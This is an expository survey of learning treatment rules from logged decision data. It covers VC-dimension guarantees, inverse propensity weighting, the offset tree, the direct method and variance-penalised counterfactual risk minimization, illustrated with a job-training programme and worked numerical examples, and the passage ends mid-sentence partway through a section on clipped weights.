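# Learning decision rules from logged data: generalisation guarantees and the cost of restricting the class of rules

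## Learning a decision rule from past decisions: the setting and the supervised theory

Many organisations record the decisions they make about people. A hospital records which patients received which drug, and an employment office records which jobseekers it sent on a course. Each entry contains what the organisation knew at the time, what it did and the outcome. Learning a decision rule from logged data means using these records to find a rule that would do better than the organisation's past practice, without running a new trial.

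Economists call this treatment choice or policy learning, and computer scientists call it the offline contextual bandit problem. The word "bandit" refers to a gambler at a row of slot machines, who sees the payout only of the machine he plays. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews the economists' results but not those from computer science or biostatistics, though he thinks reconciling the branches would be very valuable. The branches all grew out of statistical learning theory, which began in Russia in the 1960s with the related problem of learning from examples labelled with the right answer.

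### What a log leaves out

Economists have often used a log from the National Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) Study, an experiment with an American job-training programme. The sample in *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning* (2024) covers 9,223 adults who entered the study between 1987 and 1989, and records their years of education, their earlier earnings and their earnings over the following 30 months. The study chose two-thirds of applicants at random to be offered a package of training and help with job search, and turned the rest away. Six invented entries show the form of such a record.

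| Person | Years of schooling | Prior earnings ($) | Trained? | Later earnings if trained ($) | Later earnings if not trained ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1,000 | yes | 14,000 | ? |
| B | 10 | 6,000 | no | ? | 11,000 |
| C | 11 | 3,000 | yes | 17,000 | ? |
| D | 12 | 0 | yes | 9,000 | ? |
| E | 13 | 8,000 | no | ? | 21,000 |
| F | 16 | 12,000 | yes | 30,000 | ? |

Half of the outcome cells are empty, however long the log is, because each person has two potential outcomes, earnings with training and earnings without it, and only one of them occurs. The context is what the office knows before it decides, here schooling and prior earnings. The action is whether to train the person, and the reward is the result the office cares about, here later earnings. Data that show the reward for the action taken but not for the alternative actions are called logged bandit feedback.

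A policy maps each context to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Its value is the expected reward if it made every decision. In symbols, V(π) = E[r(π(x))], where x is the context of a person drawn at random, π(x) is the action the policy picks, and r(a) is the potential outcome for action a, meaning the reward that action would bring for that person.

To work out the average reward of the policy "train everyone with fewer than 12 years of schooling" on these six people, the office needs the "trained" cell for A, B and C and the "not trained" cell for D, E and F. It has these cells only for A, C and E, the people it treated as the policy would have. Their average reward is $17,333, but this estimate is biased. The lottery favoured training, so people with less schooling, whom the policy would train, had a two in three chance of matching the policy, while people with more schooling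 had a one in three chance. The average therefore gives too much weight to the less schooled. Inverse propensity estimation corrects this bias by dividing each matching reward by its chance of being observed.

That chance is the propensity, the probability with which the logging policy (whatever made the recorded decisions) chose the action it took. In the JTPA log, the logging policy is a lottery, and the propensity is two thirds for people in training and one third for the rest. An organisation that never randomised may have to estimate its propensities, which adds another source of error.

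Reweighting works only if two conditions hold. The first is overlap, which Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, write as β(a|x) ≥ τ > 0 for every action a and context x, where β is the logging policy and τ is a fixed floor. The lottery satisfies this with τ equal to one third. If the office had never trained a graduate, the log would hold no evidence on how graduates fare after training, however long it was. The second condition is that, among people with the same context, the choice of action is independent of their potential outcomes. A lottery ensures this. The condition fails if caseworkers pick the applicants who seem keenest, because the later earnings of the people they trained would reflect keenness as well as training.

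### Learning when every example carries its label

Statistical learning theory starts from data in which every example has a label. In binary classification, the learner receives examples with one of two labels, such as emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and looks for a classifier that will label new examples correctly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) set out the standard assumptions in *Statistical Learning Theory*. The n examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which can be any distribution and is unknown to the learner.

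Independence is a stronger assumption than it seems. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as an example where it fails. Laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists test a few hand-picked compounds, which do not represent the rest. A decision log is inherently flawed in a similar way because, even if the people in it are a fair sample of the population, the logging policy determines which of their outcomes appear.

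Classification theory uses losses, so for now lower values are better. The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk R(f) of a classifier f is its expected loss, here the probability of an error on a new example, and its sample risk R̂(f) is the share of errors among the n examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the classifier with the lowest sample risk from a given class. Unlike a log, labelled examples let the learner compute the sample risk of any classifier, including one that has never been used.

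If a classifier f is fixed in advance, its sample risk R̂(f) is a good estimate of its risk R(f). By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With n = 1,000 examples, the probability of a gap of five percentage points or more is below 1.4 per cent.

ERM uses the sample to choose its classifier, and the one it chooses can do badly on new points. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label is −1 if x is below one half and +1 otherwise. A classifier that memorises the label of every training point and answers +1 everywhere else makes no errors on the sample, so ERM over the class of all functions may choose it. But it is wrong on new points half the time, however large the sample.

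The remedy is to ask for closeness across the whole class at once. Let G be the largest gap |R̂(f) − R(f)| over all classifiers f in the class, let f̂ be the classifier that ERM picks, and let g be the one with the lowest true risk in the class. Then:

1. R(f̂) − R(g) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R(g)].
2. The middle bracket is at most zero, because f̂ has the lowest sample risk in the class.
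3. Each outer bracket is at most G, so R(f̂) − R(g) ≤ 2G.

If G shrinks to zero as the sample grows, the class has uniform convergence, and with enough data ERM picks a classifier that performs nearly as well as the best one in the class.

These three lines require only a score for every rule, a limit on how far any score can be from the true value, and a learner that picks the rule with the best score. They don't depend on labels, so with the signs reversed they also hold for policies. If the estimated value of every policy in the class is within G of its true value, then the true value of the policy with the highest estimate is at most 2G below that of the best policy in the class. With logged data, the hard part is finding an estimate of value for which G is small.

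### From counting rules to the VC dimension

How large G is likely to be depends on the size of the class. Suppose it holds m classifiers. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading sample risk is at most the sum of the separate chances, so

P(G ≥ ε) ≤ 2m·exp(−2nε²).

Solving for ε gives the finite-class bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, G is at most √(ln(2m/δ)/(2n)). Suppose all 9,223 JTPA entries were labelled examples and δ were 5 per cent. The bound would then be 1.4 percentage points for a single classifier, 2.4 for a thousand and 3.1 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the number of classifiers only through the logarithm.

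Most useful classes, however, are infinite. There is a threshold rule for every possible cut-off, for example, so a bound that depends on m is no help. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, the founders of the theory, solved this problem by imagining a second sample of the same size. If a classifier's sample risk is far from its true risk, it will probably also be far from its risk on the second sample, so it is enough to control the gap between its risks on the two samples. Classifiers that assign the same labels to those 2n points can be treated as the same, and there are at most 2^(2n) possible labellings. The number of labellings that the class can produce therefore replaces m in the bound. The bound goes to zero if this number grows only like a power of n, but it is worthless if the class can produce every labelling, because the logarithm of the number then grows as fast as n.

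The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, separates the two cases. It is the size of the largest set of points that a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way, or "shatter". For example, the rules "train everyone with at most c years of schooling", one for each c, have VC dimension 1. They can include or exclude a single person with 9 years of schooling, but if a second person has 13 years, no rule assigns training only to the second. Adding the reversed rules, which assign training to everyone above the cut-off, raises the dimension to 2. The larger class can label these two people in all four ways, but it cannot shatter three people with 9, 11 and 13 years, because no rule assigns training to the outer two and not the middle one.

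*Stochastic Treatment Choice with Empirical Welfare Updating* (2022) applies linear rules to the JTPA data. Each person is a point in the plane, plotted by education and prior earnings, and a rule draws a straight line and trains the people on one side of it. Three people at the corners of a triangle can receive all eight labellings, since a line can cut off any one corner or leave all three together, and either side may be the one that trains. No four people can receive every labelling. If one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates that person from the rest. If the four are corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If three or more lie in a row, no line separates a middle person from those on either side. The VC dimension is therefore 3. Three people in a row cannot receive every labelling, but this does not lower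 the VC dimension, which only requires that *some* set of three points can.

A result that several mathematicians proved independently around 1970 turns this number into a count. A class with VC dimension d can produce at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) labellings of n points, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. For lines and 100 people that makes at most 166,751 labellings, out of roughly 10^30 conceivable ones. Put this in place of m, sharpen the argument to remove a logarithm, and the outcome is the form in which Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives the bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

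G ≤ K·√((d + ln(1/δ))/n)

for some constant K. The error thus shrinks like the square root of VC dimension over sample size. To halve it takes four times the data, and a class with four times the dimension needs about four times the data for the same accuracy. For labelled examples this is close to the whole story. A matching lower bound shows that the sample size cannot be smaller by more than a constant factor, and a class with infinite VC dimension has no such guarantee at all, from ERM or from any other method.

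The VC dimension can differ from the number of adjustable parameters. Sterkenburg cites the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (2016) gives an example closer to the training office. The rule may take any shape, provided that whenever it admits an applicant it also admits anyone with the same earnings and less education, or the same education and lower earnings. This class also has infinite VC dimension. Any number of people can be lined up so that each has more education and lower earnings than the one before. Admitting one of them then never requires admitting another, so every labelling is possible. In practice, the VC dimension is finite because the data record education in whole years, so such a line can hold no more people than there are levels of education.

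These guarantees describe a learning procedure before any data are drawn. Sterkenburg warns that, strictly, they support no conclusion about the particular classifier it produces, except that the classifier came from a reliable method. They also hold for the least favourable distribution, so they can be far too pessimistic in ordinary cases.

### Two parts of the regret

So far the yardstick has been the best rule in the class. An office would rather know how far it is from the best rule of all, the first-best policy, which trains exactly those people whose context predicts a gain from training. Back in terms of value, where higher is better, the regret against the first-best policy splits in two:

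V(first-best) − V(learned) = [V(first-best) − V(best in class)] + [V(best in class) − V(learned)].

The approximation error is how far the best policy in the class falls short of the first-best policy, and the estimation error is how far the learned policy falls short of the best in the class. Usage varies a little; Sterkenburg, for example, uses "approximation error" for the whole risk of the best classifier in the class.

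Suppose that, among applicants with under 12 years of schooling, half have low prior earnings and gain $2,000 from training, while the other half have higher prior earnings and lose $1,000. A policy that uses only schooling must treat both halves alike, so its best option is to train everyone, for an average gain of $500. The first-best policy trains only the low earners, for an average gain of $1,000. The difference of $500 per person is approximation error, which more logged data would not reduce.

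Splitting the applicants into finer groups captures more of the differences between them, but each group then holds fewer people, so its average is less certain. As Opocher recounts, the economist Charles Manski analysed this trade-off in 2004 for policies that pick the action with the better average outcome in each subgroup. His bound on the worst-case regret has one term for the differences within groups, which no amount of data removes, and one for sampling noise, which falls as the number of people in each group grows. He derived sample sizes at which the finest grouping is guaranteed to have lower worst-case regret than a coarser one.

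The same happens with any nested series of classes. As the class grows, the approximation error can only fall or stay where it is, while the bound on the estimation error rises with the VC dimension. The best total usually lies somewhere in between, and the right place moves towards larger classes as data accumulate. (With a log, Brandfonbrener and colleagues add a third term, for the feedback that is missing.)

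An analyst can bound the estimation error in advance from d and n alone, whatever the distribution, but cannot do the same for the approximation error. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that, for any fixed series of growing classes, the approximation error can fall arbitrarily slowly unless one assumes something about the distribution. The estimation error may therefore be the smaller part of the regret, even though it is the part with a guarantee. Regret also depends on the benchmark. Manski compared his policies with the first-best policy, while Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, compared theirs with the best policy in a restricted class. A policy can do very well against the restricted benchmark and still miss most of the possible gain.

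### Why some restriction is unavoidable

Admitting every rule eliminates approximation error, but the no-free-lunch theorem shows that it doesn't guarantee low risk. In von Luxburg and Schölkopf's version, for every sample size and every learning method there is a distribution on which some classifier makes no errors but the method's expected risk is arbitrarily close to one half.

The theorem holds because, in a domain with far more points than the sample, any answer the method gives on an unseen point is wrong under half of all possible labellings. Its average error on unseen points, taken over all labellings, is therefore one half, so at least one labelling gives it an error of one half or more. Some methods approach the best possible risk on every distribution as the sample grows without limit, including nearest-neighbour voting if the number of neighbours grows slowly enough. They do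 not contradict the theorem, because nobody can say in advance how large a sample they will need.

Policies face the same limit. Opocher describes a result that Stoye proved in 2009 for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the context includes a continuous quantity, such as exact prior earnings, and the effect of training may differ in any way from one value to the next. Then a policy that ignores the log and trains each person with probability one half has the smallest worst-case regret. No two people have exactly the same earnings, so without an assumption that similar people respond similarly, one applicant's records are no evidence about another.

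Restricting the class changes the aim from getting close to the best rule of all to getting close to the best rule in the class, but the theorem still holds. Sterkenburg calls guarantees of this kind model-relative. If every rule in the class is poor, ERM will reliably find one of the better ones, but it will still be poor. The theory does not determine which class to choose. That choice depends on prior knowledge of the problem, and sometimes on non-statistical considerations. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* suggests that its restriction on who may enter the programme could be political, since a training scheme open only to the well educated or well paid might never get approval.

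An organisation that has a log instead of labelled examples needs to know whether the supervised guarantees still hold. The three-line argument still works if the estimated value of every rule in the class is close to its true value. Estimates this accurate are harder to get from a log, because it records only one outcome per person and contains little data on rare actions.

Uniform closeness guarantees that the estimated values rank two rules correctly only when those values differ by more than 2G. In the labelled example with a thousand classifiers, 2G is nearly five percentage points, and the estimates for the best classifiers are often closer than that.

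A bound on the estimation error does not show what restricting the class of rules excludes, since the bound would be the same even if the class left out every good rule.

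## 1998 to 2011: from prediction error to estimated policy value

Vladimir Vapnik's *Statistical Learning Theory* (1998) dealt with labelled examples. Over the next thirteen years, computer scientists with advertising logs and economists with data from randomised trials applied its ideas to decisions. Both groups needed to use their data to accurately estimate the value of every policy, including those that nobody had tried.

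### Weighting each reward by its inverse propensity

When rich and poor households answer a survey at different rates, researchers give more weight to the groups that answer less often. Inverse propensity estimation applies the same correction to logged data. If a person had a one in three chance of receiving the action she received, her record represents three people like her.

Write p(a|x) for the propensity of action a in context x, and suppose the log holds n records (xᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ). For a policy π that picks one action in each context, the inverse propensity estimate is

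V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σ rᵢ · 1[π(xᵢ) = aᵢ] / p(aᵢ|xᵢ),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the policy agrees with the logged action and 0 if it does not. For a policy that randomises, its probability of the logged action, π(aᵢ|xᵢ), takes the place of 1[…].

The policy "train everyone with fewer than 12 years of schooling" matches the recorded action in three of the six invented records, A, C and E. Its estimated value is (14,000 × 1.5 + 17,000 × 1.5 + 21,000 × 3)/6 = $18,250, compared with $17,333 for the plain average of those three outcomes.

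The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs that might have arisen equals V(π). The proof is short:

1. Fix a context x. The logging policy picks action a with probability p(a|x), so the expected value of one term in the sum is Σₐ p(a|x) · E[r(a)|x] · 1[π(x) = a] / p(a|x).
2. The propensities cancel, and only the action that π picks remains, which leaves E[r(π(x))|x].
3. The average of this over contexts is V(π).

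Step 1 assumes that, among people with the same context, the logged choice is independent of the potential outcomes. Step 2 assumes that the propensities used are the true ones and that there is overlap, because p(a|x) cannot cancel where it is zero. The estimate is unbiased as long as every propensity is positive, but the lower bound on the propensities greatly affects its precision.

Zadrozny (2005), in *One-Benefit Learning*, proved this result for deterministic policies and tested it on artificial customers, for whom a simulator could produce the benefit of either of two marketing actions. In one setting, the plain average over matching records was 120.30, while the policy's true value was 112.45. In another, the average was 180.74 and the true value was 192.74, so the plain average can be too high or too low. The weighted estimates were 112.56 and 191.86, even though Zadrozny estimated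 the propensities from the data.

### Maximising the estimate is weighted classification

If each record has the weight wᵢ = rᵢ/p(aᵢ|xᵢ), the estimate is (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · 1[π(xᵢ) = aᵢ], the total weight of the records where the policy agrees with the log, divided by n. With the context as the input and the logged action as the label, finding the policy with the highest estimate is the same as finding the classifier with the smallest weighted error, so the tools for learning from labelled examples can be used.

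Many classification programs do not handle weights well. In 2003, Bianca Zadrozny, John Langford and Naoki Abe proposed a method called costing that avoids this problem. It keeps each record with a probability proportional to its weight and trains an ordinary classifier on the records kept. It repeats this several times and averages the resulting classifiers. Zadrozny's doctoral thesis of the same year applied the idea to data in which each record shows the reward of only one action. A procedure like this that turns one learning problem into another that existing software can solve is called a reduction.

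The six records show an awkward feature of the plain weighting. The last two columns of the table show a correction from *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2008).

| Person | Schooling | Logged action | Reward ($) | Weight | Label after offset | Weight after offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | train | 14,000 | 21,000 | don't train | 3,000 |
| B | 10 | don't train | 11,000 | 33,000 | train | 15,000 |
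| C | 11 | train | 17,000 | 25,500 | train | 1,500 |
| D | 12 | train | 9,000 | 13,500 | don't train | 10,500 |
| E | 13 | don't train | 21,000 | 63,000 | don't train | 15,000 |
| F | 16 | train | 30,000 | 45,000 | train | 21,000 |

D earned $9,000 after training, the least of anyone, but her record still counts in favour of training people like her, because any positive reward counts in favour of the logged action. This does no harm over many records, since the records of similar people who went untrained count against training, and count more heavily the more those people earned. With only six records, it decides the outcome. Among rules of the form "train everyone with at most c years of schooling", the estimate with plain weights is highest, at $20,500, for a cut-off of 12 years, which means D is trained.

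Beygelzimer and Langford subtract the midpoint of the reward range from every reward. If earnings can range from $0 to $32,000, the midpoint is $16,000. A record with earnings above the midpoint keeps its label, and one with earnings below it counts in favour of the other action. Each record's weight is its distance from the midpoint divided by the propensity. Subtracting a constant lowers every policy's expected estimate by the same amount, so it changes the noise in the estimates but not the true order of the policies. With the offset, the best cut-off in the six records is 11 years, and D stays out.

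For more than two actions, Beygelzimer and Langford arrange the actions as the leaves of a binary tree, as in a knockout tournament. At each node, a classifier compares the winners from the two branches below and predicts which has the higher expected reward in the given context. Training starts at the leaves. A node trains on a record only if the classifiers below that node would have passed the record's logged action up to it, and it applies the offset as in the two-action case.

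With k actions, the offset tree guarantees that the learned policy's regret against the first-best policy is at most k − 1 times the classifier's regret, which is its error on the constructed examples minus the smallest error any classifier could achieve. For two actions the factor is 1, whereas without the offset it would be 2. Beygelzimer and Langford call the factor of 1 surprising because a log holds strictly less information than labelled data.

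They also proved that no reduction to binary classification can improve on a factor of k − 1. Suppose there are k equally common contexts, each with a different action that gives a reward of 1, while all other actions give 0. If the logged actions were chosen uniformly at random, the reward is 0 in all but 1/k of the records. A classifier can be correct on every example built from those zero-reward records, which keeps its regret to at most 1/k. Yet the policy built from it can fail to choose the rewarded action in a fraction (k − 1)/k of cases.

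Beygelzimer and Langford took 13 standard classification datasets and hid all but one action's reward in each record. On 11 of them, the offset tree made fewer errors than every version of reward prediction they tried. It made fewer errors than the older weighting method on only seven, so the case for preferring it to weighting rests more on the theorem than on these results.

The theorem measures the classifier against the best of all classifiers, which limits its usefulness when an organisation restricts its rules. If the permitted rules are straight lines and the best rule is far from a straight line, the classifier's regret stays large however long the log is, and the theorem multiplies that regret by k − 1. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that Beygelzimer and Langford did not consider restrictions on the class of policies.

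### The parallel start in econometrics

Charles Manski came to the problem from randomised trials. In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), he called his policies "conditional empirical success rules". For each subgroup, they pick the action with the better average outcome in the trial.

His bound on the worst-case regret combines the loss from a wrong choice with the chance of making it. Suppose that in some group one action is better by Δ. Choosing the other action loses Δ, but the larger Δ is, the less likely the trial is to favour that action. If outcomes lie in a range of width M, and nₐ and n_b people in the group received the two actions, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a mistake to exp(−2Δ²/(M²s)), where s = 1/nₐ + 1/n_b. The expected loss is at most Δ times this bound. The product is largest at Δ = M√s/2, where it equals ½·e^(−½)·M·√s, or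 about 0.30·M·√s. Averaging this maximum over the groups, weighted by their shares of the population, gives the closed form that Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, restate and use to choose sample sizes.

The JTPA study had 9,223 people, two thirds of whom were offered training. If earnings are assumed to lie between $0 and $60,000, the bound is about $400 per person for a rule that treats everybody alike. For ten groups of equal size, it is about $1,270 per person, relative to the best rule that can distinguish between those groups.

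Kitagawa and Tetenov later pointed out that Manski's rules are a case of maximising estimated value. The policy class contains every way of assigning actions to the groups, and the propensity is the observed share of each group that received an action. With K groups and two actions, the class contains 2^K policies. The logarithm of that number is proportional to K, so a bound based on counting policies scales as √(K/n). Manski's bound scales the same way when the groups are equal in size.

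### The step of the proof that changes

The proof for a general class of policies uses the same three-line argument and sum over m rules as the supervised proof. It differs in the step that bounds how far a single rule's score can differ from its expected value.

Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of the terms in the average. With labels, each term is an error of 0 or 1. In the inverse propensity estimate, with rewards between 0 and 1 and propensities of at least τ, a term can be as large as 1/τ. For terms in a range of width b, the bound in the inequality is 2·exp(−2nε²/b²), so the limit on G is 1/τ times as large as it is with labels.

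Strehl, Langford and colleagues (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, proved a guarantee of this form. When the propensities are known, the policy with the highest estimate satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(learned) ≥ V(best supported) − (2/τ) · √(ln(2m/δ)/(2n)).

"Best supported" means the best policy in the class among those whose chosen action has a propensity above τ in every context. This is a weaker comparison than the best policy in the class. An excellent policy that relies on rare actions doesn't count, and the method may fail to find it. (Strehl and colleagues raise any propensity below τ to τ, a form of clipping, so that rare actions receive too low an estimate and not too high a one.)

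Suppose an organisation has 10,000 records, rewards between 0 and 1, and 1,000 candidate policies, and wants 95 per cent confidence. Then ln(2m/δ) = ln(2 × 1,000/0.05) = ln 40,000, which is about 10.6. The table compares full feedback, in which every record shows the outcome of every action, with a log whose lowest propensity is 0.05.

| Data and inequality | Limit on G | G | Regret against the best in class, 2G |
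|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback, Hoeffding | √(10.6/20,000) | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Log, Hoeffding | 20 × √(10.6/20,000) | 0.460 | 0.92 |
| Log, Bernstein | √(2 × 20 × 10.6/10,000) + 20 × 10.6/30,000 | 0.206 + 0.007 | 0.43 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, guaranteeing that a policy is at most 0.92 below the best is close to no guarantee, because even the worst possible policy could be only 1 below.

The last row uses Bernstein's inequality, which depends on both the variance σ² of the terms and their range b. It limits the gap to √(2σ²L/n) + bL/(3n), where L = ln(2m/δ). The variance is far smaller than b², because a weight of 20 arises only when the logging policy took an action that it takes one time in twenty. In a context where the policy's action has propensity p, the expected square of a term is p · (r/p)² = r²/p. This is at most 1/τ, or 20, whereas the square of the largest possible term is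 400. The main part of the bound therefore grows with √(1/τ) rather than 1/τ.

Even so, with outcomes missing, the organisation would need about 800,000 records by Bernstein's inequality, or four million by Hoeffding's, to match the 0.046 obtained with full feedback.

These are worst cases, in which every policy in the class always picks actions that the log rarely contains. If instead each policy's action had a propensity of 0.5 for 90% of people and 0.05 for the other 10%, the average of 1/p would be 3.8, and Bernstein's inequality would give a regret of about 0.19. Hoeffding's would still give 0.92, because it depends only on the largest weight. Subtracting the offset of one half from each reward also helps, because rewards are then at most one half in absolute value. The variance is then at most 5 instead of 20, and the 0.43 in the table falls to about 0.21.

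Beygelzimer and Langford give a case in which, with the offset, the supervised bound applies unchanged to logged data. There are two actions, exactly one of which has a reward of 1 in each record, and the logging policy chose between them with equal probability. A reward of 0 for the chosen action shows that the other would have received 1, so every record is equivalent to a labelled example.

### Logs without recorded propensities

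Strehl and colleagues were mainly interested in companies that had never randomised and had no recorded propensities. They used changes of policy over time as the source of randomness. If a website always showed one advertisement on Monday and another on Tuesday, with equal traffic on both days, the combined log looks as if a policy had chosen between the two by tossing a coin. This holds only if Monday's and Tuesday's visitors come from the same population and the company did not switch advertisements in response to the data used for the evaluation.

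Errors in the estimated propensities then enter the guarantee, and the small floor magnifies them. The full bound adds 2/τ times the root-mean-square error of the propensities, taking the action with the largest error in each context. With a floor of 0.05, a typical error of 0.01 adds 0.4 to the possible regret, nearly as much as the sampling error in the Bernstein row.

In practice the method did better than that. Strehl and colleagues had 64.7 million visits to Yahoo!'s front page for which the site had picked the news story at random, so they could calculate any policy's true click rate very precisely. They extracted the records that a non-random learning algorithm would have produced and estimated a policy's click rate from those alone. The estimates were reasonably accurate over a wide range of floors, but too high when the floor was tiny. Wrongly assuming that the log was uniformly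 random would have put the policy's click rate at 2.4 times that of random choice, which was far too high.

### Predicting the rewards instead

The direct method is a more obvious way to use a log, and it requires no propensities. It fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the reward from the context and the action, then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward.

It rests on realizability, the assumption that the family of models contains the true reward function. If the predictions are within ε of the true expected rewards for every context and action, the regret against the first-best policy is at most 2ε, by the same three-line argument as before. If the family does not contain the true reward function, more data will not correct this. For example, if training raises earnings for half the applicants and lowers them for the other half, a model in which training changes everyone's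 earnings by the same amount can still recommend only training everybody or training nobody. A longer log makes the estimate of that amount more precise but does not remove this restriction.

A model with low average prediction error can still produce a poor policy. Beygelzimer and Langford showed that when logged actions are drawn uniformly from k options, the regret against the first-best policy is at most √(2k · e), where e is the excess squared error of the predictions, and that this bound can be reached. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and an excess error of 0.01, the regret can be as large as 0.2. This happens when the model overestimates the reward of a poor action and underestimates that of a good one by just enough to reverse their ranking.

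Uneven logs make this worse. Strehl and colleagues describe a log in which one action appears a million times and another a hundred times. A model that minimises its average error will fit the common action closely, but it can be badly wrong about the rare one with little effect on that average. The policy chooses the action with the higher predicted reward, however few examples the prediction rests on, so it will choose the rare action if the model overestimates that action's reward by enough.

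Strehl and colleagues saw something like this in a month of data from an online advertising company, with about 880,000 advertisements. They trained the reward model on 35 million page views and tested the resulting policies on later ones. The plain direct method scored zero, with an upper confidence limit of 0.0071 clicks per view. They tested it on far fewer records than the other policies, and the zero might only have meant that it chose good advertisements missing from the log. However, when they checked the advertisements it chose, they found the choices implausible.

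A modified version did much better, with an estimated 0.0132 clicks per view against 0.0111 for random choice. It still predicted rewards, but it weighted the training records by inverse propensity and chose only from advertisements that had already appeared on the same page. So the problem was the unweighted fit and the unlimited choice of actions, and reward prediction itself may be sound. The test did not show that the new policy would beat the company's own system, which had a click rate of 0.0213, because the method is designed to underestimate new policies.

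The choice between the two approaches depends on what an organisation knows. If it randomised its decisions, it knows the propensities exactly and can use the inverse propensity estimate without a model of rewards. An organisation that understands its outcomes well but not its past decisions may prefer the direct method, which also tends to have less variance. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied doubly robust estimates to this problem. These combine the two approaches and are accurate if either the propensities or the reward model is accurate.

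### When the log never contains an action

If the log never contains an action, neither approach can help without further assumptions. Suppose an office has never trained a graduate, and that untrained graduates have an average reward of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training might raise this average to 1 or lower it to 0. The log would be the same in both cases, because nobody has observed the reward of a trained graduate, so any method that learns from the log must treat graduates the same way in both. Compared with the better choice, training them loses 0.5 per graduate if training is harmful, and not training them loses 0.5 if it is beneficial. Training half of them at random still loses an average of 0.25 per graduate in either case.

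A log can contain every action many times and still not be enough to estimate a policy's value. *Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) gives an example with two equally common contexts and two actions. The logging policy always takes action 0 in context 0 and action 1 in context 1, so each action makes up half the log. The policy under evaluation does the opposite, so the log has no data on the action it would take in either context.

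| Context | Action | In the log? | Reward in world 1 | Reward in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |

The logged rows are identical in both worlds, but the new policy's value is 0 in world 1 and 1 in world 2, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. The inverse propensity estimate is 0 in both because the new policy never chooses the logged action. The direct method would also return the same number in both, which its model would extrapolate from the other context.

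Langford and colleagues found that the difficulty disappears if the logging policy ignores the context. Even rotating through the actions works, provided each one comes up often, because the people who receive an action are then a fair sample of everyone. Most organisations do look at the context before they decide, so they must either assume something about the rewards they have never seen or accept some restriction like the one in Strehl and colleagues' guarantee, which compares the learned policy only with policies that the log supports. Later guarantees don't require overlap for the whole class, but they still need the log to cover the policy used as the benchmark.

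## 2015: estimates of unequal precision and variance-penalised learning

G is the largest gap between estimated and true value across the class, so one badly estimated policy is enough to make it large. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) bases a learning method on the observation that some policies can be estimated from a log far more precisely than others. Inverse propensity weighting (also called importance weighting) gives precise estimates for policies that resemble the logging policy and poor ones for policies that often take actions the logging policy rarely took.

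Suppose a log holds 1,000 records, and the logging policy took one action 95% of the time and another 5%. Each action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so "always take the common action" and "always take the rare action" both have a value of 0.5. The estimate for the common action uses about 950 matching records with weights just above 1, and its standard error is 0.017. The estimate for the rare action uses about 50 records, each with a weight of 20, and its standard error is 0.099. Both estimates are unbiased, but the standard error for the rare action is about six times as large.

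### When the noisiest policy wins

Unequal precision does the most harm when a learner picks the highest of many estimates. Suppose one policy has a true value of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.01, while 100 others have a true value of 0.40 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.10. The largest of 100 standard normal errors is about 2.5 on average, so the highest of the 100 noisy estimates will be around 0.40 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.65.

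| Policy | True value | Standard error | Typical estimate | Estimate minus three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The precise policy | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| The highest-scoring of the 100 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Plain maximisation picks one of the worse policies and loses 0.10. It would pick the better policy in fewer than one log in a million. If three standard errors are subtracted from every estimate, the better policy is chosen instead. A noisy policy would then need an estimate above about 0.77 to be chosen, and the chance that any of the 100 noisy policies has one that high is about 1%.

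A longer log would also solve the problem. With 100 times as many records, the noisy policies would have standard errors of 0.01, and the highest score among them would be about 0.43. Real policies share records, so their errors are correlated, and 100 similar policies are less likely to produce a lucky score than 100 independent ones.

In *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, Maurer and Pontil (2009) had already tried such a penalty on ordinary losses, where lower is better. In their simulation, a learner chose among 500 options from samples of 10 to 500 observations. Adding 2.5 standard errors to each average loss led to better choices than taking the lowest average, but the improvement was small compared with the best option's loss of about 0.25. Maurer and Pontil also drew each option's noise independently of its average loss, so noisy options were on average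 no better than precise ones, which may not be true in a decision log.

### Clipped weights

Swaminathan and Joachims used losses between −1 and 0, so lower is better, and a loss is a reward between 0 and 1 with a minus sign. (The range matters, because adding a constant to every loss can change which policy wins.) For a record with loss ℓᵢ and propensity pᵢ, the weight is wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ. If pᵢ is tiny, a single record can dominate the estimate, so they capped the weights at a constant M:

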